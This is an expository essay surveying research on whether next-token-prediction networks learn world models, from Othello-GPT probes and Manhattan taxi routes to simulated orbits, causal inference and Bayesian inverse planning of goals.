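A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because it rules out only the encoding that the experimenter thought to test. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Similarly, a linear probe for what a character wants might fail because the network encodes it relative to another character or to the narrator.

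A successful probe also needs a comparison. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that someone could correctly guess about 80 per cent of the squares from the moves without ever flipping a disc. Garg's linear probe for black and white reached only 74 per cent, so its score gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent, which is strong evidence that the network does track them.

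### Seven language models

Othello-GPT's success might be specific to its network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the same two collections of games. Trained on the full set of random games, every model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Earlier training on language gave no consistent advantage and often made the models worse at Othello.

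Yuan and Søgaard wanted to avoid probes, which can pick up accidental correlations, so they looked for a linear map from one model's activations on Othello games to another's. The "unsupervised" version finds this map without being given matching pairs of activations. It trains a separate network to classify which model a vector came from, adjusts the map until that network can no longer do so accurately, and then refines the map. The result is the average cosine similarity between the aligned activations, where 100 per cent means they point in the same direction.

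Their abstract claims that all the models reach "up to 99% accuracy" in unsupervised grounding, meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. But the alignment scores they report compare language models with each other, not with a board. The unsupervised scores range from 72.6 to 97.2 per cent. Two models could agree this well because both keep a record of the same moves.

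The models in this comparison had also seen only 20,000 games each. With that much training on random games, their top choice was an illegal move between 24 and 38 per cent of the time, so whatever they had in common was not a reliable grasp of the position. Yuan and Søgaard consider their evidence stronger than the earlier probes. The probes are arguably stronger, because they compare a network with the true board, and the edits show that the network uses what the probes find.

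### Many local rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) examined how the network trained on random games gets from the moves to the board. They found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule, roughly, shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied.

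This rule is often wrong because it also fires when the disc on B4 or C4 was already "mine", and later layers then have to correct the result. Lin and colleagues saw the model's representation of squares switch back and forth from layer to layer, as expected if the model were combining many unreliable rules.

They found similar specialisation in the step from board to legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, such as a particular diagonal ending in a particular corner. Single neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in a game.

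Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron fired. Trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for most of the variation in how strongly 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fired. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's accuracy high, while removing them lowered it sharply.

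The rules explain only part of the mechanism. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that detect one pattern and looked at moves that were legal because of it. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore matter more for moves that their own pattern makes legal, but in most cases the network still gave those moves some probability by other means.

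### Whether the rules replace the board

The edits are evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, although a set of local rules could in principle predict moves directly from earlier ones without doing so. Changing the state of one square altered the predictions for all the moves that depended on it, as should happen if many later computations use the same record of that square.

Local rules and a board representation are therefore compatible. The rules describe how the network computes, with earlier rules producing the board representation and later rules using it. Singh and colleagues' trees take the state of the board as input, and they worked about as well when they used the board read from the network's activations.

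The network's design also makes a more compact method unlikely. A person would update the board move by move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. A reader commented under the post that any algorithm looks like a mass of unrelated local checks once a machine runs its steps in parallel. Lin and colleagues call their work an interim report and do not rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules.

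If a network represents the board, it should make the same predictions after any two move orders that lead to the same position. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that tested this. A network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A network trained on random games did not fail in this way.

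Even that network doesn't always rely on its reconstructed board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network sometimes predicted the correct moves at an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares were first correct. This became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the board at that stage still changed the predictions, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent at move 58.

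A further experiment suggests that the board code is fairly abstract. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once. In one pair, the second game removed trapped discs instead of flipping them. Probes fitted on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as that game's own probes. In another pair, the rules were identical but the names of the squares were scrambled, and a single rotation of the activations mapped one game's board code almost exactly onto the other's. These networks were trained on both games, so the results show sharing between familiar games but not whether the code would carry over to a new one.

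### No player's goal to infer

Othello is an unusually favourable case for learning a world model, because the state of the board helps predict every move. In the middle of a typical game, 30 squares might be empty and 10 of them legal moves. A predictor that uses only which squares are empty needs $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits to encode the next move, while one that uses the whole board needs $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$, about 1.6 bits fewer. Few facts about the world described in a novel would reduce the bits needed per word by nearly as much.

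The same calculation shows why the main result doesn't show whether a network learns about goals. In the random games every legal move was equally likely, so no predictor could achieve a loss below 3.3 bits. Nobody was trying to win, so a network could not have lowered its loss by representing a player's plan.

The players in the championship games did have a goal, but the network trained on those games represented the board much less accurately. The cause is unclear because this network was trained on less than a hundredth of the data and on a different kind of game. Yuan and Søgaard's error rates suggest that the amount of data matters considerably. Their GPT-2, without earlier language training, chose illegal moves 5.6 per cent of the time after training on the full championship set and 13.6 per cent of the time after training on 200,000 random games.

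Li and colleagues found one hint that the network had learned strategy. They edited the network's representation of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of its preferred move fell. After training on random games, the squares that affected this probability were almost always those that made the move legal. After training on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as they would to an expert choosing a good move. But a network can learn which positions strong players favour without representing that they want to win, and nobody in these experiments probed for a player's aim or edited it. Adam Karvonen later came closer to such a test by looking for a property of the player, as well as the position, in a chess network trained on human games.

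## Planetary orbits and taxi routes: accurate prediction without the underlying structure

Othello-GPT almost never picks an illegal move, but that alone would be weak evidence that it represents the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show why in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal as long as its column has room. On a grid with 1,000 rows, a program that always gives every column a probability of one seventh, with no information about the discs already played, predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

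They also prove that if a model is exactly right about which tokens can come next after every sequence, it has recovered the rules completely. Real networks are only ever nearly right, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues used the pick-up and drop-off points of New York taxi rides and a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence consisted of an origin and a destination, followed by a compass direction for each block. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

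All three networks produced valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time when given new pairs of origin and destination. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97 per cent of cases.

The researchers then tested whether these abilities came from a coherent map. They counted a continuation as allowed by the network if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. Two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, must allow the same continuations, and the compression score measures how often the network allows the same ones after both routes. Two different situations must differ in at least one allowed continuation, and the distinction scores measure how well the network identifies these differences. Precision is the share of the differences it identifies that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences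 that it identifies.

| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score of 0.50 for random walks depends heavily on the 1 per cent threshold. At 0.01 per cent, it rises to 0.79 and the distinction score barely falls, so the random-walk network's map is probably better than its score in the table suggests. The other two networks have poor distinction scores at every threshold.

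Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes, adding a false street only where a route was otherwise impossible. Some streets on the map were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would need flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the network's map.

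Then they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, it fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half its turns were detours.

A network trained only on efficient routes has hardly any examples of what to do after a wrong turn. The random-walk network also had about 40 times as many training tokens as the shortest-route network, but the extra data can't fully explain its better results. The traffic network was as large as the random-walk network and had more than a third as many tokens, yet it did no better than the shortest-route network. The Othello networks show the same pattern, with compression scores of 0.98 after training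 on random games and 0.00 after training on championship games.

This complicates the argument that a model learns about minds by learning to predict text. Most human text describes purposeful behaviour. Unlike random behaviour, purposeful behaviour carries information about goals, but it includes fewer of the situations that would reveal how the world works.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Newton's laws explain that shape and also let us calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict positions also learns the physics behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of coordinates, for a total of 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million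 weights then learned to predict the next token.

On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

The test of its physics used the force between a planet and the sun,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on a new task, to output this force. They began with our own solar system and gave the true force at 1 per cent of the observations. The network's predictions for the rest were poor.

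The researchers next fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force in about 10,000 solar systems, then applied it to five samples of new systems. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, found a different law in the model's predictions for each sample. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. The same regression found Newton's law in all five samples from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

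The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit and the network saw only orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit, which removes the masses. In the larger test, they included two labelled moments from every test system in the training data, leaving only the distance to vary. The regression also failed to find Newton's law when they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The failure seems real, but the five strange formulas may exaggerate it, because a regression will fit some formula to almost any set of bad predictions.

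A smaller test used three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received an orbit of 450 positions with the force given at ten of them, but the prompt did not identify those numbers as forces. Most of the values the models filled in for the other positions were inaccurate. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so the difficulty here was recognising that it applied.

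### The inductive bias probe

The force test covers one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also built a general test, which relies on the guesses a learner with little data has to make about cases it hasn't seen. They argue that if a network has learned the board in Othello, its guesses on a new task should depend on the board.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after a sequence $x$, such as the board after a list of moves. The researchers gave every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences. They recorded the labels it then gave to other sequences, and did this for 100 different random labellings. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the label that the network gives to $x$ after fine-tuning on the dataset $D$, the two scores are

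$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big].$$

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. Both measures are necessary because a network that gives every sequence the same label would satisfy the first without distinguishing any states. The published scores are rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

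Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on Othello and on a "lattice", a line of five positions where a walker steps left, steps right or stays put. They compared transformers to four architectures that carry a memory forward from token to token. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a network without pretraining and the second is for one pretrained to predict the next token in the game or the lattice.

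| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

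Every pretrained network chose legal tokens more than 99 per cent of the time. Pretraining improved most of the scores on the lattice, but on Othello it made the transformer no better at respecting boards and worse at distinguishing them. The scores also depend on how much labelled data the network gets. More data made the Othello transformer better at distinguishing boards but worse at respecting them. With 10 examples instead of 100, it scored 0.86 for respecting boards and 0.36 for distinguishing them, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

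For orbits, the researchers replaced the random labels with numbers computed from the masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

### States with the same legal moves

The networks may have been guessing by which tokens could legally come next, rather than by state. To check this, Vafa and colleagues split D-IB into two parts. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different Othello boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 on pairs that allowed different moves. The gap was in the same direction for all five designs on both tasks.

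They also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The output boards often had mistakes but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true board.

The lattice shows why the training loss permits this. From positions 2, 3 and 4 the walker can go left, right or stay, each with probability one third. An ideal predictor has an expected loss of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits on the next token at all three positions, and so does a network that represents them identically. The difference between the positions affects only later predictions. After a step to the left, a walker from position 2 is at the end of the line and cannot go left again, while a walker from position 4 can.

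A transformer can merge these positions without predicting any worse, because it can reread the text and recount the steps when the difference begins to matter. The small transformers trained on RRXOR still kept such states distinct, and Vafa and colleagues' networks only tended to merge them, since 0.46 is well above zero.

The same could happen when a model predicts what people say. A friend and a swindler may open a conversation with the same words, and treating them alike at that point would not make the model's predictions less accurate.

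### Absent, or not used by fine-tuning?

A network may fail after fine-tuning for at least three reasons. It may never have represented the structure, it may have learned during fine-tuning to use something else in its activations, or fine-tuning may have damaged an existing representation of the structure.

The successful probes and edits on Othello-GPT make the first explanation very unlikely for Othello. Vafa and colleagues used a different transformer in 2025, but it had learned from the same kind of data and played about as well. Their results also suggest that it had learned something about the board. When they fine-tuned it to say which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent without pretraining.

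The activations of an Othello network also contain the last move, the move number and much else, and many rules based on these would fit 100 random labels. A low score on the inductive bias probe therefore means fine-tuning uses other information before it uses the board. The network can still represent the board and use it to predict moves.

The evidence on orbits is less clear. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, attributes their result to the fine-tuning. It compares a network before and after fine-tuning on force data in which one of the masses never varied. After fine-tuning, a linear probe recovered speed and distance less accurately (the correlation fell by about 0.15) but recovered mass as well as before. A probe that did not change the network's weights recovered the physical signal.

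The reply concludes that the fine-tuned network no longer represented the distance that Newton's law requires. That seems too strong, since a drop of 0.15 suggests the representation weakened but didn't disappear. The larger force dataset of Vafa and colleagues also varied the masses, so a constant mass can't explain all their results.

Another reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), accepts that the transformer did not learn Newton's physics and looks for the cause in its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a token, so two neighbouring points in space could start out as unrelated to the network as any two words. According to *From Kepler to Newton*, predicting the coordinates directly as numbers solves this problem. (Vafa and colleagues had tried that too, but found that tokens gave better predictions.)

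The same reply finds that context length determines which world model a transformer learns. This makes sense because a network given a long stretch of orbit can fit an ellipse and read off the next point, as Kepler might have done. Given only the last few positions, it has to work out how the velocity is changing, which is close to working out the force.

Since the simulated planets did not affect one another, the ellipse also described the data almost perfectly. A network that learned the ellipse would have learned a real regularity, but one that doesn't describe forces. Vafa and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that this network's knowledge of orbits didn't carry over to a new task, and weaker evidence about what the network represented before fine-tuning.

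### When the data show every state

How the data present a problem can also determine whether a network learns the problem's structure. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) invented worlds with at least 1,024 numbered states and two actions, L and R, that undo each other. If L leads from state 5 to state 9, then R must lead from 9 to 5. They trained small transformers on 95 per cent of the possible steps and tested them on the rest, all of which could be deduced from the training data.

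In "next-state" training, the network was given short paths with every state written out. It learned every step in the training data but did no better than chance on other steps, getting at most 0.4 per cent correct. Detkov and Thomson increased the network from 0.33 million to 10 million weights, the world to 8,192 states and the training time to 300,000 steps, but none of these changes helped.

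In "compositional" training, the network had to predict where two actions would lead without seeing the state in between. With the same paths in the largest world, it got 97 per cent of the held-out steps right.

A table with one entry for each state and action gives the lowest possible training loss when the current state is always visible, even if it lacks entries for pairs that never appear in training. When the state between two actions is hidden, the network has to use its own result for the first action as the starting point for the second, which seems to encourage a shared code for both actions. Othello transcripts likewise leave out the board, so a network has to work out its state from the moves.

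The failure therefore depends on what the data state explicitly, and is not a general limit of next-token prediction. Detkov and Thomson's experiment supports this. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on facts from Wikidata about 512 people, using invented names. One version of the data included the intermediate person, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", while the other left her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". They used ordinary next-token prediction for both versions.

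After training on the first phrasing, the models inferred about 1 per cent of the unstated facts. After training on the second, they inferred 73 per cent of the facts about grandparents and 45 per cent of those that required reversing a relation such as predecessor and successor. The models did not learn to infer "Ines's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Ines" with either phrasing, probably because a parent can have several children.

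Even with compositional training, accuracy fell as the required chain of inferences grew longer. In a world where the order of two actions made no difference, a transformer trained on two-action paths recovered 95 per cent of the missing steps that followed directly from the data. It recovered 49 per cent of those that first required inferring another missing step, and 15 per cent of those that required one more round of inference. Training on four-action paths raised the second figure from 49 to 95 per cent.

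### Using effects to predict causes

A model may also learn which things go together without learning which causes which. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) studied this with random networks of 64 linked quantities. Each quantity's value is computed from its direct causes, or "parents", and its sign is then flipped with some probability $p$. The resulting value appears in the training data and determines the quantities further down the chain.

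Let $\mu$ be the value before any flip. The best prediction from the parents alone is $(1-2p)\mu$. Arpit proves that when the effects come earlier in the text, a predictor that also uses them has a lower training loss but a higher error against $\mu$.

When $\mu = 1$ and $p = 0.25$, the parents-only predictor outputs 0.5. Its expected squared error is 0.75 against the flipped value and 0.25 against $\mu$. If an effect reveals the flipped value exactly, a predictor that uses the effect has zero error against that value, but its expected squared error against $\mu$ is 1 because it outputs −1 a quarter of the time.

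In the experiments, transformers trained on sequences in random order relied on the effects, as the theorem predicts. Others trained only on sequences with causes before effects, so their training didn't teach them to use or ignore effects that came first. When effects came first in the test, these transformers' errors rose sharply with the number of effects. Wider transformers and more training data helped when few effects came first, but not much when there were many. Arpit reduced the errors by moving effects to the front of some training sequences and training the transformer to give the same answer as for the original sequence.

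The theorem shows a defect only if we want $\mu$. The training loss rewards predicting the value that appears in the text, and effects are legitimate evidence of that value, just as a wet street is evidence of rain. Inferring goals also means reasoning from effect to cause, because an action is an effect of the goal behind it. The networks that had only seen causes first are more worrying, because their errors show that a rule that works in one order can fail in another.

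### Counterfactual questions without counterfactual examples

Other experiments had much better results. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict passive data can learn only associations, so they cannot work out what would happen if someone intervened, or what would have happened if things had been different. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested this in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, using 59,049 small causal models, each with four variables and ten weights of −1, 0 or 1.

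The network learned from two kinds of text. "Data" strings gave the name of a causal model, any variables the experimenters had set by hand, and noisy values for all four variables. "Inference" strings gave some observed values and a change to the model, followed by the correct answer to the counterfactual question. For 1,000 of the causal models, the network saw only data strings.

On counterfactual questions about those 1,000 causal models, the network's average error was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a method that always gave the average answer. For the causal models with both kinds of string, its error was 0.017. The network had therefore combined a general method, learned from inference strings about other models, with facts it had to extract from noisy data. Butkus and Kriegeskorte also used linear probes to read many of the causal models' weights from the network's activations. In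 the example they show, changing the network's internal representation of one weight shifted its answers to those that the altered causal model implies.

This is evidence that the same network contains the information, uses it and carries it over. It doesn't contradict the orbit results, because the data differ in several important ways.

The training strings contained interventions with randomly chosen values, so the network was trained on situations that passive observation would rarely produce. Random walks and random Othello games have the same advantage over shortest routes and championship games. The data were also plentiful for such small causal models. Specifying ten weights with three possible values each takes less than 16 bits, and over 300 training passes the network received about 3,000 data strings for each held-out model.

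Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network had also seen more than half a million worked answers in each pass through the data, and it could not predict these well without the weights, whereas the orbits could be predicted without the force. Their test then used a familiar format and a new combination of things that the network had practised. Vafa and colleagues asked for a new kind of output and fine-tuned their network to produce it, which is a harder test because it requires using knowledge that the original training had never required.

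Butkus and Kriegeskorte point out that ordinary language also describes interventions and causal reasoning. In their example from Alice in Wonderland, Alice works out what she could do if a cake made her larger or smaller, and then eats it. The passage describes an action, the reasoning behind it and its result, whereas a list of planetary positions contains no description of gravity.

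## Explaining people's actions by their goals

Alice eats the cake because she wants to get into the garden, and a reader who knows this can predict much of what she does next. The argument that predicting text teaches a model about people depends on people's goals usually shaping their actions closely enough that a predictor does better by inferring those goals than by using simpler rules. Cognitive scientists have turned the assumption that goals shape actions into a mathematical model of inverse planning, which makes numerical predictions they can test.

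### Planning in reverse

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare inferring a goal from actions to the way vision recovers a scene from an image. Computer graphics does the reverse of vision, producing an image from a scene.

The forward half of the model describes an agent that usually, but not always, picks a good action. Let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ for an agent with goal $g$. In a maze, this is minus the total cost of getting to the goal if the agent starts with that action. The agent then picks $a$ with probability

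$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses good actions. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, and at a very high $\beta$ it always takes the best action. Suppose one step puts the agent on a route of length 5 and another puts it on a route of length 7. With $\beta = 1$, the agent takes the step onto the shorter route 88 per cent of the time.

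Bayes' rule runs the model backwards. After actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in situations $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \propto P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, g),$$

where $P(g)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. To predict the next action, the observer computes the same sum over goals as an ideal predictor of text, except that a theory of planning now supplies the probability of each action given the goal.

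That probability could also come from experience. Baker and colleagues mention earlier systems that estimated it from large records of past actions, and note that a planning model can make predictions in a new place without such a record. A language model is trained on an enormous record of what people do, so it could learn which actions usually go with which goals without computing any plans.

### Aliens in a maze

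Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving across a grid towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

A wall, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap, stood between the alien and goals A and B, which were in the two right-hand corners. An alien that walked around a solid wall could have been heading for either corner. If a gap offered a shortcut to B and the alien walked around the wall anyway, B was less likely to be its goal. The participants reasoned this way and gave B a lower rating when the alien had ignored a gap.

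The researchers compared these ratings with four models. In the first, the alien has a single fixed goal. In the second, its goal can change along the way. In the third, it can have a subgoal, a place it wants to visit first. The fourth is a heuristic that uses only the alien's last move and treats whatever lies in that direction as its goal.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw the alien's path and judged which goal it had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw an alien reach its goal up to four times and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements.

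| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the last-move heuristic did almost as well as the best planning model because an alien's latest step usually shows its goal. The two differed when the latest steps fitted both goals, A and B, but the earlier path did not. In one such case, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the alien had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, while the heuristic rated A and B about equally.

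The third experiment comes closest to testing whether goals help prediction. When an alien had made the same detour from several starting points, people expected it to make that detour again from a new starting point, and they were more confident when the detour was longer. The subgoal model's predictions follow the same pattern, because without a subgoal, every extra step has to be explained by chance. The last-move heuristic has no natural way to predict a whole route from a new starting point, and an extended version did poorly.

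No single model performed best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose whichever kind of goal best explains the animations as a whole, and they show that an ideal learner would choose the same model people seemed to use in each experiment. This explanation is reasonable, but they developed it after seeing the results. The best value of $\beta$ also varied between experiments, from 0.5 to 5.

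### Explaining an action and causing it

Because the experimenters designed the aliens' paths, the results show how people explain movement but can't show that planning produces it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that our mental models of other people may be oversimplified, as our intuitive physics sometimes is.

A model that learns from text could predict it better by learning our everyday theory of action, even where that theory is wrong about the brain. Text reflects how writers explain actions, because novelists and reporters choose which of a person's movements to mention, and novelists also decide what their characters do. For example, a shopper in a story has usually come for something, even though real shoppers may wander in out of habit.

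In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) recruited 222 people for an online treasure hunt. To reach some treasures, participants needed an amulet from one of several wizards. They didn't know which wizard had it, but another player did. On each turn, participants could move or, for a smaller penalty, watch the other player take a step.

The researchers' main model infers the other player's goal and compares the drawbacks of watching with those of searching alone. The number of steps it spent watching correlated at 0.83 with the number people spent, which is about as high as possible given that the correlation between two halves of the participants was 0.80. Models that did not infer goals watched for much longer than people did. On one map, people stopped watching after about four steps, when they could tell that the other player's route would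 reveal nothing useful.

So a planning model can predict both people's own choices and their explanations. But each participant saw ten different maps and earned a bonus for leftover points, which favours planning over habit.

### Plans that fail

One bad plan can make a whole series of actions go wrong, but the inverse-planning formula treats each mistake as an independent random slip. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models mistakes as the result of limited planning. The agent looks ahead through a limited number of possible states, carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each a goal and a partial plan, and drops those that don't fit the agent's actions.

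The main test was a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one run, the agent spends its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. It should have collected two other keys first, so now it can't reach the gem. The observer still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. Some earlier methods can't do this because they assume the agent's goal is always achievable.

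In another run, the agent sets off, then turns back for a second key. A model with random slips treats the turn as a slip that reverses earlier steps, so it keeps favouring the yellow gem. The limited planner switches to favouring the blue gem, as people do. Over ten runs, six of them inefficient or failed, its inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the model with random slips. Only eight people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

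Tan and colleagues also tested their method on the actions of five people, who produced 30 runs each. Three quarters of the way through a run, the method's top choice was the true goal in 79 per cent of the gem mazes, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. When the goal was to spell one of five words with lettered blocks, it was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Limited planning therefore seems to describe fairly well how people solve such puzzles. Tan and colleagues point out that observers outside the laboratory don't have a short list of possible goals to choose from.

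### Goal against habit

A small example shows what knowing a goal is worth in bits, and when a simpler rule is worth just as much. An agent in a long corridor is heading for the door at one end, and the left and right doors are equally likely. At every step it moves towards its door with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. (A wrong move makes the remaining route two steps longer, so this corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.1$.)

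A predictor that ignores goals gives each direction a probability of one half and pays 1 bit a step, or 10 bits over ten steps. A predictor that knows the goal pays on average

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469$$

bits a step, or 4.69 bits over ten steps.

A predictor that has to infer the goal needs 1 bit for the first step. If that step is to the right, the odds on the right-hand door become 9 to 1, and the probability of another step to the right is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two steps to the right, it is 0.89. The expected total is at most 5.69 bits, because describing the goal and the steps together takes 1 + 4.69 bits, and describing the steps alone can't take more. Inferring the goal therefore saves at least 4.31 of the 10 bits.

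But a predictor can save exactly as much without inferring a goal. If the agent has taken $d$ more steps to the right than to the left, the odds on the right-hand door are $9^d$ to 1, and

$$P(\text{next step right}) = \frac{0.9 \times 9^d + 0.1}{9^d + 1}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on $d$. A program could count the steps in each direction and look up the answer in a table, with no information about doors. Its rule would be that an agent that has mostly gone right will go right again, which is how we would describe a habit.

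Probes and interventions can show that information is present and used, but they would not distinguish these two predictors. The logarithm of the odds is $d \log 9$, so a linear probe could read the probable goal perfectly from a network that only counts. Changing the network's count would also change its predictions just as changing an inferred goal should. Only testing the predictors in a new situation can help tell them apart.

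Suppose the agent, which has gone right nine times out of ten so far, meets a wall, and the only way around it starts with a step to the left. A predictor that has inferred the goal and has the wall in its input gives "left" a probability of 0.9, while the counting program still gives "right" about 0.9. If the agent goes left 90% of the time in this situation, the average loss on this step is 0.469 bits for the first predictor and 3.0 bits for the counting program. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe claim this advantage for inferred goals in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, because inferred goals can be used to predict what an agent will do in new situations or when the constraints on it change.

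After seeing enough walls on the right, a counting program could add a rule to expect a step to the left at such walls. It would need more rules for locked doors and puddles. Goal inference has the advantage when the obstacles are varied and each is too rare to be worth learning separately. The improvement in prediction can still be small. If the wall appears once in every 1,000 steps, predicting correctly there saves an average of only 0.0025 bits per step.

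### Habit, convention and error

Much of what people do comes from habit rather than from planning toward a goal. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that the brain has two systems for choosing actions. One plans with a model of the world, and the other repeats what has worked before without predicting the result. For example, a commuter who drives to her old office the morning after her firm has moved is acting from habit. A count of her past trips would have predicted this better than her goal of getting to work.

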